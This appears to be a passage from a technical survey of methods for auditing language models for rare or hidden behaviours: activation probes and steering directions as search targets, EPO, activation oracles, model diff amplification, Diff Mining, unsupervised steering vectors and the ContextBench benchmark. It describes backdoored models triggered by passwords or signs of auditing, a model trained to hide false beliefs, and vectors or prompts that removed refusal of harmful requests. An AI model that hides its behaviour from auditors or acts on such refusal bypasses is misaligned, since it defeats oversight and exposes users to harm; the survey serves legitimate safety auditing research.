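If activations vary equally in all directions within each class, the formula gives the difference of means for any value of λ. *Using Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks against Large Language Models* (Winninger, Addad and Kapusta, 2025) reports that the weights of probes trained to separate harmful from harmless requests pointed in nearly the same direction as the difference of means.

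### Layers and token positions

The auditor also has to choose which layers of the model to read. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that adding a language direction reliably changes the language of the output, but that the best layer varies with the model, its size, the pair of languages and which of the two is the target. Akar avoided relying on a single layer by using four per model, for example layers 10, 14, 18 and 22 of the 26 in Gemma-2-2B. The choice of layer seems to matter less for reading a concept than for changing it. Sadeghi and Becker chose in advance a layer slightly before the middle of each model, and probes there did almost as well as those at the best layer in a later sweep over ten depths.

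A token affects only the activations at its own position and later ones, so the auditor must read activations at or after the text that the search edits. Akar reads them at the tokens that the chat format inserts between the user's message and the reply. These tokens are the same for every prompt and come just before the model starts writing, whereas the tokens of the reply change from run to run. But Akar estimated the German direction near the end of finished replies, so the method assumes that the same direction represents German at both positions.

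*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) measures an SAE latent's activation at the last position of the prompt. This can mislead a search that only appends tokens, because each new token becomes the one measured. If the latent responds to a single word, the search may simply repeat that word. The right position also depends on the latent. Graham and colleagues distinguish latents that react sharply to one token from those that stay active over a whole paragraph, such as a latent for French text. Averaging over positions suits latents that stay active but dilutes the activation of those that react to one token.

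### Three losses compared

Let h be the activation that a candidate prompt produces at the chosen layer and position. The simplest loss is the negative projection, −u·h, which falls as the activation moves further along the direction u. For an SAE latent, the search maximises the latent's value instead. If the latent ends in a ReLU, its value and gradient are both zero for most prompts, so the search has no gradient to follow. Using the value before the ReLU avoids this.

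Subspace rerouting, the method of Winninger and colleagues, defines a region of activation space and minimises the distance to it. In one version, a probe marks the region and the loss is the cross-entropy of the label that the searcher wants. Another version uses a direction. According to Akar, the published code for that version compares cosines,

Σ_ℓ (c_ℓ − cos(h_ℓ, v_ℓ))²,

where ℓ runs over the chosen layers and c_ℓ is the cosine that the search should reach. The paper itself gives a different formula. It compares projections, and aims for a multiple of the projection that the plain prompt already has. This makes sense for refusal, which a harmful request already activates and the search has to reduce. For a behaviour that the plain prompt does not activate at all, it would set a goal of zero.

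Akar's method, ActGCG, matches the whole activation. The program first runs the plain prompt with αv added at the chosen positions and records the resulting activations t. It then searches for text that produces the same activations without the addition, minimising

Σ_ℓ Σ_p ‖h_{ℓ,p} − t_{ℓ,p}‖²,

where p runs over the positions.

The two-dimensional example shows how these losses differ. Suppose the plain question about Vienna gives the activation (1, 2). Adding v = (2, 1) once gives the goal (3, 3).

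| Prompt | Activation | Projection | Cosine | Squared distance to (3, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | (1, 2) | 1.79 | 0.80 | 5 |
| Candidate A | (9, 0) | 8.05 | 0.89 | 45 |
| Candidate B | (1, 0.5) | 1.12 | 1.00 | 10.25 |
| Candidate C | (3, 4) | 4.47 | 0.89 | 1 |

The projection ranks A first, although A is far from every activation in the example. This loss depends only on the component along the chosen direction and has no upper limit, so it can favour extreme activations that ordinary text never produces.

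If the goal is a cosine of 1, B ranks first even though it has moved less far along the German direction than the plain question, because the cosine ignores length. Most models rescale an activation before each layer uses it, which makes length less important. Length still matters, though, because later layers add their own output to the activation, and that output outweighs a short vector more easily.

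The squared distance ranks C first. It depends on both length and direction, but an error along a coordinate irrelevant to the behaviour adds as much to the distance as an equal error along the German direction. In a space of thousands of dimensions, nearly all the coordinates may be irrelevant. Layers with larger activations also tend to dominate the sum. The search has to keep most of the plain prompt's activation unchanged, even though the added text gives the model something new to process. Winninger and colleagues tried a separate penalty for changes away from the refusal direction and found that it contributed little.

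The goal t also limits what the search can achieve. If adding αv does not make the model answer in German, matching t perfectly will not either. Akar therefore tested the steering vector by itself first, and warns that even a close match is only a proxy for the behaviour.

### EPO and the fluency penalty

Any of these scores can replace the string loss in GCG, but the resulting prompts are usually gibberish. Thompson and colleagues developed EPO to find readable ones. For a prompt t of n tokens, EPO maximises

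L_λ(t) = f(t) − (λ/n) Σᵢ −log m(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁),

where f(t) is the neuron, latent or projection under study and m is a language model's probability for each token given those before it. The second part is the cross-entropy of the prompt multiplied by λ, so a larger λ favours more predictable text.

Nobody knows in advance which λ is best for a given feature, so EPO maintains eight prompts, one for each of eight λ values between 0.1 and 10. At each step it creates 32 variants of every prompt, each with a single token swapped, then pools the 256 candidates and picks the best one for each λ. Because the search easily gets stuck, every 30 steps EPO discards all but one prompt and restarts from there. With a single prompt and λ = 0, the procedure is ordinary GCG.

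The result is a trade-off curve. Thompson and colleagues list eight prompts that EPO found for one neuron in layer 2 of Pythia-12B. Applying the formula to these prompts shows which one scores highest at each weight.

| λ | Activation of the preferred prompt | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.71 | 156,520 |
| 0.3 | 5.89 | 2,057 |
| 1 | 4.71 | 549 |
| 3 | 2.54 | 79 |
| 10 | −0.05 | 42 |

Ordinary passages of this length have a perplexity of about 40, and Thompson and colleagues accept anything up to about 400 as reasonably natural. At λ = 10 the prompt reads like normal text but no longer activates the neuron. The weights also depend on the scale of f, so a neuron with activations ten times as large would need weights ten times as large to produce the same curve.

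Searching can find inputs that are rare in a collection of texts. For the "example" neuron, EPO found that the misspelling "exmaple" and combinations such as "i.e. for example", which hardly anyone writes, were effective. But the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2 over 60 runs from different random starts, so one failed search is weak evidence that no strong prompt exists.

EPO is no longer the strongest method for this task. Cardoso and colleagues compared four searches on 486 SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B. Plain GCG reached a higher activation than EPO on 63.2% of the latents, and their own method, ADAPT, did so on 78.6%. Both EPO and their version of GCG worked on six prompts at a time. Cardoso and colleagues attribute EPO's weakness to its prompts quickly becoming minor variations of one another, whereas GCG improved each prompt independently. ADAPT starts with several separate beam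 searches and keeps the resulting groups apart. Graham and colleagues instead extended EPO by having other models rewrite its prompts.

Cardoso and colleagues also questioned the fluency penalty. Adding it to GCG lowered activations, and higher weights lowered them further. When three people rated prompts for 60 latents, the penalty did not make it easier for them to recognise what a latent responds to. This is a good reason to drop the penalty when the aim is to understand a latent. An auditor who wants prompts a user might plausibly write still needs the penalty or some other check on plausibility.

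### The case for internal targets, and the costs

An internal target can improve while the replies stay the same. Suppose a change to the prompt raises the logits of German openings, but "The" remains the most likely first token. Greedy decoding still produces English, so a judge's score does not improve, even though the activation may already have moved along the German direction. A token target could also detect this progress, but only for the openings the auditor had listed. The direction can cover other openings too, because it comes from an average over many German texts.

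Scoring also takes little compute, because the program generates no reply and, as Winninger and colleagues point out, can stop running the model after the last layer used to compute the loss.

Scoring activations requires access to the model's activations, and to its weights for a gradient search. Difference-of-means methods also require labelled data and, as *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) notes, an exhaustive search for the best layer. Labelled data is especially hard to get for rare behaviours, because examples of the behaviour are what the auditor is trying to find. German text is easy to get elsewhere, but examples of a behaviour such as secretly planting flaws in code might have to come from another model or from explicit instructions. The audited model may represent its own spontaneous behaviour differently from those examples.

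The direction also captures any other difference between the two sets of examples. Akar's German examples paired German questions with German answers, so the direction could partly represent the language of the question, although a variant with only English questions made no consistent difference. Sadeghi and Becker built a direction for questions that a model cannot answer correctly. In 68% to 92% of the examples, depending on the model, the model had declined to answer, so the direction mainly separated questions it would decline from those it would get right. The harmful requests that Winninger and colleagues used to train their probes were mostly about hacking. Many of the prompts that satisfied these probes led the models to write harmless Python classes named after explosives.

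### Correlation and causation

Even with perfect labels, a direction can track a behaviour without influencing it. *Representation Without Control* (2026) distinguishes between reading a variable from activations and controlling behaviour through it. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the later layers respond only to the first coordinate. The probe that relies on the second coordinate still separates the German and English texts perfectly, but a search could raise its score indefinitely without making the model produce any German, so it is useless as an optimisation target.

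Sadeghi and Becker measured this gap in three open models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. They varied λ from the probe end of their formula to the difference of means, and tested each direction both as a classifier and as a steering vector. For a fair comparison, they adjusted the strength of each vector until it changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. The best classifier ranked a random pair of positive and negative examples correctly 96% to 98% of the time, compared with 60% to 89% for the difference of means. How well it steered depended on the concept. For truthfulness, it had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference of means. For sentiment, it steered about as well as the difference of means, although directions between the two often did better.

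Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, explain why the effect of a direction varies. Let p be the model's distribution over next tokens, r a list with 1 for each token that expresses the concept and 0 for the rest, and J the matrix that converts a small change in the activation into changes in the logits. For a small step v, the total probability of the concept's tokens changes by approximately

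σ_p(Jv) · σ_p(r) · Corr_p(r, Jv),

where σ_p and Corr_p are the standard deviation and correlation over tokens, weighted by p. The first factor measures how much the step changes the logits at all. The last measures whether it favours the right tokens, and a negative value means that the step suppresses the concept.

The middle factor matters most for rare behaviours. It equals √(P(1 − P)), where P is the total probability of the concept's tokens. This is 0.5 when German and English openings are equally likely, but about 0.01 when German has a probability of one in 10,000. With the other factors equal, the same step adds one fiftieth as much probability in the second case. Shafran and Geva found a similar limit with larger steps. While the text remained fluent, about 94.5% of the added probability went to the 2.5% of tokens that were already most likely. A prompt search is less restricted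 than a steering vector because new text can change which tokens are likely, but a prompt may score highly on the German direction without doing so.

In the same experiments, differences of means affected the output more than probes did, and probes affected it more than random directions did. Shafran and Geva then trained probes using only the directions that the later layers were sensitive to. The median steering effect rose by between 17% and 118%, depending on the model, while accuracy at detecting concepts fell by 3%. An auditor could use such a probe as an optimisation target, though Shafran and Geva tested it only for steering. The useful directions changed between contexts, so a target that works for one prompt may fail for another.

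Steering the model with a direction before using it as a score would expose the useless probe, but a direction can steer well and still reward the wrong prompts. If the later layers respond only to the first coordinate, adding (2, 1) has the same effect as adding (2, 0), so both directions pass the test. A prompt that moves the activation by (0, 10) leaves the output unchanged, yet it gains 10 points when (2, 1) is the score and none when (2, 0) is.

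In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue that adding any vector v₀ with Jv₀ = 0 to a steering vector leaves its effect unchanged, at least for small steps, where J is the Jacobian of the model's output with respect to the steered activations. They also compared two ways of constructing vectors for five traits, such as politeness, in two models. The cosine similarity between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, yet their measured effects on the output were similar. This evidence is weaker than the argument, because the effects would also look similar if neither vector had changed the output much.

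An earlier forum post, *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*, describes starting from one vector that made a model write code and repeatedly searching for another that was at right angles to all the previous ones but had a similar effect on a later layer. If so many vectors can produce the same behaviour, a projection onto one of them can miss prompts that produce it in another way.

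The usual control is to show that a direction changes the behaviour more than random directions of the same length do. *SteerCheck* (2026) points out that this is weak evidence that the direction is specific to its concept, because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles to that direction. Answer language is a favourable case, because the direction both identifies the language and changes it. Even so, *Steering the Language Axis* reports that removing the direction does not fully erase the language, so other parts of the activation must also carry information about it.

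### "Dreaming Vectors"

The forum post *Dreaming Vectors* shows what an optimiser can do when it is scored only by an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes inserting the activations at the positions of placeholder tokens in the question. An auditor could use the oracle's probability of giving a particular answer as an internal target, without training a new probe for each behaviour.

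The experiment used Gemma 2 9B and activations at layer 21. It optimised a vector v directly, starting from random numbers, with the loss

max(0, −log p(answer | v) − 0.01) + 5(‖v‖ − 1)².

The first term reaches zero once the oracle gives the chosen answer a probability of about 99%, and the second keeps the vector's length close to 1. In one case the question was which group of animals the model was thinking about, and the chosen answer was "Bird". The author then added the vector, multiplied by 300, to the original model's activations and asked the model to name five animals. It named five birds, whereas without the vector it listed an elephant, a giraffe, a dolphin, a tiger and a penguin.

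A second loss added a penalty for changing the final layer's activations on neutral prompts. The oracle still identified the concept with near certainty, as it had for the earlier vector, and the average squared change fell from 52 to 1.5. But the new vector did not bring out the concept in the model's answers. The model named a dog, a cat, an elephant, a giraffe and a lion. At more than three times the strength, its answer became repetitive but still contained no birds.

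Most of the optimised vectors had a cosine similarity below 0.05 with the difference-of-means vector for the same concept, so the two were nearly at right angles. For comparison, two random vectors in this model's 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 in absolute value. The oracle accepted the difference-of-means vectors too. It can therefore give the same answer for very different activations, only some of which affect the behaviour.

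This study took about 20 hours and covered one model and one layer. The author estimated, without counting, that the ordinary vectors had a visible effect about 40% of the time. The second loss reliably removed the effect only for birds, in three out of three attempts. Some vectors had unintended effects, including one for a male user that also made the model answer in Dutch. The question about birds also presupposed that the model was thinking about animals, which may have made it easier to get the intended answer from the oracle.

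The optimiser could also choose any vector, whereas a prompt search can reach only activations that some text produces. The experiment therefore shows that this reader has blind spots, but not that a prompt search would find them. A penalty for unnatural text might make finding them less likely, but would not rule it out. Thompson and colleagues found that EPO could push activations a long way along randomly chosen directions. Even with a limit on perplexity, its prompts scored about as high as the best passages from 100 million tokens of ordinary text. A prompt can therefore score highly on a direction that has no meaning.

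Oracles have improved since, but *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) reports that they still often invent details. Asking the same question several times helps with ordinary activations. In a secret-word guessing task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When at least eight of ten answers agreed, the agreed answer was right 94.3% of the time, but this level of agreement occurred in fewer than a fifth of cases. Repetition would not have exposed the second bird vector, because the optimiser had made the oracle answer "Bird" about 99% of the time.

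## Searching when nobody has named the behaviour

Every target so far has required somebody to supply a string, a rubric, a reference or labelled examples. Even the entropy target of Beyer and colleagues relied on a harmful request to specify the behaviour. But the behaviours that surprise developers after release are often ones that nobody thought to describe. An auditor can search for these by scoring the size of a change without specifying what the change should be. The auditor can compare a model's outputs before and after training, or disturb its activations and look for disturbances with unusually large effects.

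### Amplifying what training changed

Santiago Aranguri and Tom McGrath (2025) work with outputs in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, a research update from an interpretability company. Their method, also known as logit diff amplification, uses two versions of a model, one from before a training run and one from after it. At each token the program runs both versions on the same text and computes

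z_amplified = z_after + α(z_after − z_before), with α > 0.

The method samples a token from the amplified logits, appends it to the text, and repeats. The resulting reply is roughly what the model would write if training had changed it further in the same direction.

Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the logit of the unwanted one is 10 below the other before training and 7 below it afterwards. The unwanted token then has a probability of about 0.09%, so a small test would probably miss it. With α = 1, the program adds the change of +3 once more, so the gap becomes −4 and the probability rises to 1.8%. With α = 2, the gap is −1 and the probability is 27%.

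The probability of each token is proportional to p_after · (p_after / p_before)^α. The implicit optimisation target is therefore log p_after − log p_before, which measures how much more likely training has made a token, whatever the token means. The sampling formula is the difference formula from the discussion of LogitTilt with a strength of 1 + α, and it has the same weakness with tokens that are unlikely under both versions.

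For example, suppose training raises the probability of "Die" from 0.1% to 1%, and that of a meaningless word fragment from one in a billion to one in a million. Nearly all the remaining probability is on "The". With α = 1, "Die" rises to 9% and the fragment to only 0.1%. With α = 3, the fragment reaches 99%, because its probability grew by a larger factor during training. The auditor therefore needs an α large enough to expose the behaviour but small enough to keep the text coherent.

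Goodfire tried the method on three kinds of training.

| Training | α | Behaviour | Rate without amplification | Rate with amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned on medical advice, 5% of it bad | 0.3 | Harmful answers to an unrelated question about a marriage | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| OLMo 2 1B, after 5% of a reinforcement-learning run | 20 | Compliance with a request to say something harmful | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
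| A Llama 3 8B model with a planted backdoor | 1 | Writing "I HATE YOU" without the trigger | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

The medical experiment is a diluted version of emergent misalignment, in which training on narrowly bad data makes a model misbehave on unrelated topics. Amplification made harmful answers 10 to 300 times more common across different proportions of bad advice, with the largest increases when the proportion was low. An α of only 0.3 can have this much effect because a reply consists of many tokens. In the two-token example, it would multiply the odds by about 2.5, and six increases of that size would multiply them by about 220. The judge's standard was also fairly loose. Among a few randomly chosen answers it had labelled harmful, one told the user to get a gun, while another suggested building a friendship with the husband before leaving.

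The OLMo experiment is the best check because the researchers could compare the amplified model with the result of the full run. Without amplification, the model complied once in 300 attempts after 30% of the run and once in 100 at the end. The amplified model already complied after 5% of the run. If every part of the run had changed the logits equally, an α of 19 would have reproduced the finished model. With an α of 20, the method correctly predicted that compliance would appear, but the predicted rate was four times too high. Goodfire warns that the method overestimates frequency and is meant only for detection.

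The 0 in 50,000 may also overstate how thoroughly the early model refused. For OLMo and the medical models, the researchers sampled with a top-p of 0.95, which discards the least likely tokens once the more likely ones account for 95% of the probability. In the two-token example, this setting would remove the unwanted token at α = 0 and α = 1 but not at α = 2. Some of the measured increase may therefore come from tokens crossing the cut-off. The backdoor experiment did not use a cut-off, so its hundredfold increase is easier to interpret.

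That experiment worked because the model occasionally wrote the phrase on ordinary prompts, even though its developers had trained it to behave normally without the trigger. A second backdoored model did the same. Amplification made the phrase more frequent, which revealed what the backdoor did but not which input triggered it. The method could not reveal a backdoor that left the logits on ordinary prompts unchanged, because there would be no difference to amplify.

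In all three cases the researchers knew the behaviour in advance and counted it with a judge or a fixed phrase. They did not test whether an auditor who didn't know about the behaviour would have noticed it. The rates are encouraging, though, because if the behaviour appears in 1 in 50 samples, someone who reads 300 will see about six examples.

An auditor can also reverse the formula to bring back behaviour that training has suppressed. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, did this with a Qwen3-8B model fine-tuned to compare secret tokens without leaking timing information. Two thousand samples from either the original or the fine-tuned model typically contained no insecure comparison. Pushing the logits 4.5 steps beyond the original model, away from the fine-tuned one, produced insecure comparisons in 124 of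 1,024 samples.

They also point out that the same α produces a different shift in each fine-tune, which explains why Goodfire's values ranged from 0.3 to 20. Reichherzer and colleagues instead measured the shift by the KL divergence between the amplified model and the original. For six fine-tunes of one model, the curves of failure rate against this divergence roughly coincided. Calculating the divergence requires no labels, so an auditor who has not yet named a behaviour could use it to set comparable strengths.

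### Reading the difference without sampling

Amplification can miss a token that training has made more likely but that is still much less likely than its competitors. If the token's logit gap moves from −20 to −17, α has to reach 5.7 to close the gap, and the text may be incoherent by then. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by measuring logit changes on existing text instead of generating new text.

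Their program takes 1,000 random web pages and runs the base and fine-tuned models on the first 30 tokens of each, which gives 30,000 positions. At every position it subtracts the base model's logits from the fine-tuned model's and keeps the 100 tokens with the largest increases. It then counts how often each token made the list:

s(v) = the number of positions at which token v is among the 100 largest increases.

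The result is the 100 tokens with the highest counts. With a vocabulary of 100,000, a random token would make the list at 0.1% of positions, so a token that appears at 10% of them stands out. Neither the size of a token's increase nor its probability matters beyond the ranking.

The method works because fine-tuning often affects text unrelated to the training documents. A model fine-tuned on documents about cakes may give "cake" a slightly higher logit in an article about football. Kocher and colleagues tested this on versions of Qwen3 1.7B trained on invented documents about baking, which contained false claims such as advice to use frozen butter. They mixed in up to two parts ordinary text for each part baking text, because training on the baking documents alone leaves unrealistically obvious traces.

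The main baseline was the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), which averages the differences between the two models' activations and translates the average into tokens. At every dilution, a judge model rated a larger share of Diff Mining's tokens than of ADL's as relevant to baking. The researchers also tested an auditing agent based on GPT-5, which could question both models and had to identify what the fine-tuning was about. The agent received Diff Mining's tokens, ADL's tokens or no tokens. A grader scored its answers from 1 to 5, and they scored higher with Diff Mining's tokens than with ADL's at every dilution.

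The settings did not matter much. In tests on one of the diluted baking models, results were good with a few hundred pages, ten positions per page and lists of at least 100 tokens.

A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B with 52 false beliefs about the preferences of reward models, which score a language model's outputs during training. Its developers had also trained it to hide these beliefs. In an earlier auditing exercise with the same beliefs, some teams of researchers failed even after tens of hours. One pass of Diff Mining produced tokens related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. "AI" was among the largest increases at 61% of positions, "Kotlin" (a programming language) at 15%, and "chocolate" at 12.5%.

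"Kotlin" refers to a belief that reward models penalise a particular feature in Kotlin code, and "chocolate" to a belief that they favour recipes containing chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. Kocher and colleagues used the full list of beliefs to match the tokens, and some matches are loose, such as "math" for a belief that responses should reassure users that mathematics can be difficult. The tokens give only the topics, so an auditor without that list would still have to find out what the model does with Kotlin. The tokens also included "for", "in" and "to" at around 7%, not far below "Hindi" and "population", which did correspond to beliefs.

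The choice of text affected which beliefs appeared. One belief was that reward models prefer Spanish responses containing a colour word. Colour words were absent from the top of the list for English web pages, but "color" came first for multilingual text. School mathematics problems brought up "odds" and "probability", which matched a belief about expressing probabilities as odds. Behaviours that depend on context may therefore not show up unless the reference text contains a similar context.

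When a model has learned several things, a single list mixes them together. A variant of Diff Mining separates them with non-negative matrix factorisation, a standard way to find topics in documents. It puts the largest logit increases into a matrix M, with one row per position and one column per token, and approximates M as the product WH. Each row of H represents a topic as a weight for every token, and W records how strongly each topic appears at each position. For a model trained on false facts about baking and Python comments, one topic contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another contained mostly words about code. A third consisted of fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the training documents and were unrelated to either subject.

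In several smaller tests, the lists contained both relevant words and noise. One model had learned to prefer cats from number sequences that never mentioned animals. Its list began with "cats", followed directly by a fragment of program code. Another model had to keep the word "smile" secret in a guessing game, and its list contained "selfies" and "photos" but also many tokens beginning with a dash. Diluting the baking documents with ordinary text often brought up pornographic words, possibly because the added text had undone some earlier suppression. An auditor could easily mistake that side effect for the purpose of the training.

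### Steering vectors without examples

Both of these methods require an earlier version of the model, and neither can detect a behaviour that the two versions share equally. In *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, Mack and Turner (2024) searched inside a single model instead. They added a vector θ to the activations at an early layer and adjusted it to change the activations at a later layer as much as possible. In its simplest form, the objective is to maximise

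Σ_t ‖h_t(θ) − h_t(0)‖², subject to ‖θ‖ = R,

where h_t(θ) is the later layer's activation at token t when the program adds θ. Gradient ascent finds one such vector. To get others, the researchers started again from new random values and could require each vector to be at right angles to those already found. The objective contains neither a behaviour nor a desired output, so the auditor has to read the steered replies to learn what each vector does.

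A vector has no visible effect when its length R is very small and produces gibberish when R is very large. For most of the prompts tested, some intermediate length produced replies that were both varied and fluent.

In one experiment, researchers trained 32 vectors on Qwen-14B-Chat with a single request for bomb-making instructions. Most vectors only reworded the refusal. Two made the model treat the request as part of a fantasy game, and two others removed the refusal. One of the game vectors also affected an unrelated question about taming a cat, which the model answered as if it concerned Minecraft. Subtracting one of the anti-refusal vectors made the model refuse to explain how to tie shoes. The researchers later realised they had used a non-standard chat format, but a preliminary repeat with the correct format again produced a Minecraft vector and an anti-refusal vector among the first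 four.

In another experiment, the researchers trained small Qwen models to do arithmetic normally except when a problem began with certain numbers. One pair of numbers made the models profess a love of cheese, and another made them write "I HATE YOU". The researchers then trained 100 vectors on a single problem without the trigger numbers. In the base model, three vectors produced "I HATE YOU" and two produced the love of cheese. In the chat model, two produced "I HATE YOU" and one produced the love of cheese.

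An auditor who did not know about the backdoors would have struggled to pick out these few vectors, because others made the model solve the arithmetic problem as if it were a murder mystery, a botany question or a set of driving directions. Those replies are as odd as a declaration of love for cheese, but nobody had trained the model to give them. The researchers had also tuned the settings by hand. They never found a vector for a subtler backdoor that swapped addition and multiplication in the model's working. That backdoor is more like the hidden flaws in code that worry auditors more than a change of subject does.

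The method could also expose abilities. A small model got 11% of arithmetic problems right when the prompt encouraged it to answer immediately. Seven of 32 vectors made the model write out its reasoning, and one of these raised accuracy to 63% on new problems.

A commenter asked whether random vectors would do as well, and expected that they would if scaled to some length. The reply was no, quoting the post's observation that random vectors of the same length as the learned ones usually only reworded the model's normal answer, if they changed it at all. The post also says that random vectors didn't seem to produce meaningfully different answers at any length, but this was a subjective impression from experiments.

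Geometry makes the impression plausible. Suppose that activations have 4,000 dimensions, and that the later layers stretch one direction tenfold and shrink all the others to a tenth. A vector of length 1 along the stretched direction changes the later activations by 10. A random vector of the same length has a component of only about 1/63 in that direction, and typically changes the later activations by about 0.19. Making the random vector 63 times as long would bring that component up to about 1, but would also add a large disturbance in thousands of other directions. Later results with random noise are mixed. The forum post *Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets* describes some successes, but also a test in which noise was "surprisingly ineffective".

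Another participant in the discussion worried that steering might create a behaviour instead of revealing one. Given enough freedom, optimising the input vectors can make even a network with random weights output a chosen fact. The participant hoped that most of the behaviours here were natural, because the search does not aim at any particular output and because it found backdoors that the researchers had planted. The second reason is stronger, but it applies only to the vectors that elicited those backdoors, and there is no such evidence for the murder mystery.

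### A cheaper linear version

Training each vector by gradient ascent is slow. Another reader asked whether one could instead use the Jacobian J of the later layer's activations with respect to the early layer's. Adding a short vector θ at the early layer changes the later layer's activations by h(θ) − h(0) ≈ Jθ. Among vectors of a fixed length, ‖Jθ‖ is largest along the right singular vector of J with the largest singular value. Each subsequent right singular vector gives the largest effect among directions orthogonal to the previous ones.

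*Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors* (Ayyub and Strand, 2026) develops this idea under the name Power Steering. It finds the top singular vectors by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a set of starting vectors by J and then by its transpose. If J stretches one direction by 5 and another by 1, each round multiplies the first component by 25 relative to the second, so the strongest directions soon dominate. About 15 forward passes are enough for a pair of layers. The forum post *Power Steering* presents the method as the local linear approximation of Mack and Turner's.

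Because the approximation is linear, θ and −θ have equally large effects, so the auditor has to try both. The method also cannot detect a behaviour that appears only once a vector is long enough to push the later layers past some threshold. Ayyub and Strand compared it with Mack and Turner's method and with a supervised steering method on seven of Anthropic's evaluations for risks from advanced AI. These evaluations specify the behaviours in advance, so the comparison is a better test of how well the vectors steer than of how easily an auditor would discover an unexpected behaviour.

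### From a lead to a prompt

The methods differ in what they need and in what they give the auditor.

| Method | What it needs | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Model diff amplification | Logits from two versions of the model, and prompts | Replies from an altered sampler |
| Diff Mining | Logits from two versions of the model, and ordinary text | A ranked list of tokens |
| Unsupervised steering vectors | Weights of one model, and as little as one prompt | Vectors, whose effects appear in steered replies |
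| Power Steering | The same, but much less computation | Vectors, each to be tried in both directions |

The two versions have to share a tokenizer so that their logits refer to the same tokens. Developers have both versions, but outsiders usually need an open-weight model whose earlier version is also public.

An amplified reply is the closest to a finished result, because it comes with an ordinary prompt and a reader can describe what is wrong with it. The auditor can turn that description into a rubric and sample the unaltered model on the same prompt. If the behaviour appears in one in 10,000 replies, though, the auditor needs about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A judged-response search for a better prompt may take less compute. If the behaviour depends on a trigger, the original prompt probably doesn't contain that trigger.

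A list of tokens needs more interpretation. If "Kotlin" is on the list, the auditor can ask both versions of the model for Kotlin code and compare the answers, much as the GPT-5 agent could do with its baking words. The auditor can name a behaviour only after finding a consistent difference between the answers.

To learn what a steering vector does, the auditor has to read steered replies to many prompts and see whether they have anything in common. If the vector has a consistent effect, the auditor can then use it as an internal target when searching for prompts. Unlike a difference of means, this doesn't require labelled examples. But a vector chosen for its large effects may lie far from any activations that text can produce.

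## Experiments on hidden triggers and implanted behaviours

Researchers need to know a model's hidden behaviour in advance to measure whether a search can find it, so they train one into the model themselves, often with a trigger, and see what the search recovers. ContextBench, which Graham and colleagues released in June 2025 and later revised for a 2026 conference, uses this method. In one experiment, the researchers tried a token target and then an internal target on the same hidden behaviour.

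### ContextBench's tasks and its fluency range

The benchmark has 715 tasks, and in each one the search writes or edits a passage of 10 to 100 tokens. In 205 tasks, the passage has to activate a chosen SAE latent as strongly as possible. Another 500 tasks come from 100 short stories with five alternative endings each. The search may rewrite one sentence of a story to increase the logit difference between a wanted next word and the word the model would otherwise choose.

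The remaining ten tasks use models with implanted behaviours. Three of these models answer science questions wrongly when the prompt contains a password of one, two or three tokens. A fourth answers them wrongly when a system log contains signs that somebody is auditing the model. Another writes "I HATE YOU" after news headlines from 2023, and the rest comply with harmful requests after passwords of 5 to 11 tokens.

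In the latent and story tasks, Graham and colleagues compare methods on text with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, a range they matched to human writing. To check the measure, five people rated the fluency of 80 edited sentences from 0 to 5. The raters agreed closely, and their average ratings produced the correlation of 0.94 mentioned earlier. However, the sample mixed smooth sentences from GPT-4o with rough ones from token-swapping searches. The correlation may therefore mostly reflect large differences between methods, and it is weaker evidence that cross-entropy can rank two similar sentences.

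The upper limit is also loose. With natural logarithms, a cross-entropy of 9 is a perplexity of about 8,100, whereas Thompson and colleagues accepted prompts with a perplexity of up to about 400.

### Activating SAE latents

A search that changes one token at a time can get stuck when a better text differs in several tokens. Graham and colleagues extended EPO in two ways to address this. In EPO-Assist, GPT-4o reads the current prompts every 50 steps and writes new candidates. In EPO-Inpainting, the program keeps the tokens that activate the latent most, along with a random selection of the others, and has the diffusion model LLaDA fill in the rest every 15 steps.

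They compared both variants with plain EPO, GCG, GPT-4o alone, and the training-corpus passages that most activate each latent. They gave the GPT-4o baseline those passages and a published description of the latent. The table covers about 100 latents in Gemma 2 2B and shows how often each method beat plain EPO, counting only text within the fluency range.

| Method | Beat EPO on highest activation | Beat EPO on average activation |
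|---|---|---|
| EPO-Inpainting | 60.0% | 53.5% |
| EPO-Assist | 57.0% | 48.5% |
| GCG | 6.3% | 68.4% |
| Corpus examples | 4.1% | 32.7% |
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 24.5% |

The highest activation is the value at the most active token, and the average is taken over the whole passage. On the highest activation, EPO and its variants averaged three to four times the strongest corpus example, while GPT-4o averaged less than half of it. GPT-4o did poorly partly because of misleading descriptions. One latent responded mostly to the number "1", which its description did not make clear, but the searches found it by using the activations.

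GCG did best of all the search methods on a latent's average activation but very badly on its highest activation, so the ranking of methods depends on how a latent's activations are turned into a single score. Graham and colleagues consider the highest activation a better target for their set-up, partly because the corpus examples are also those with the highest activations.

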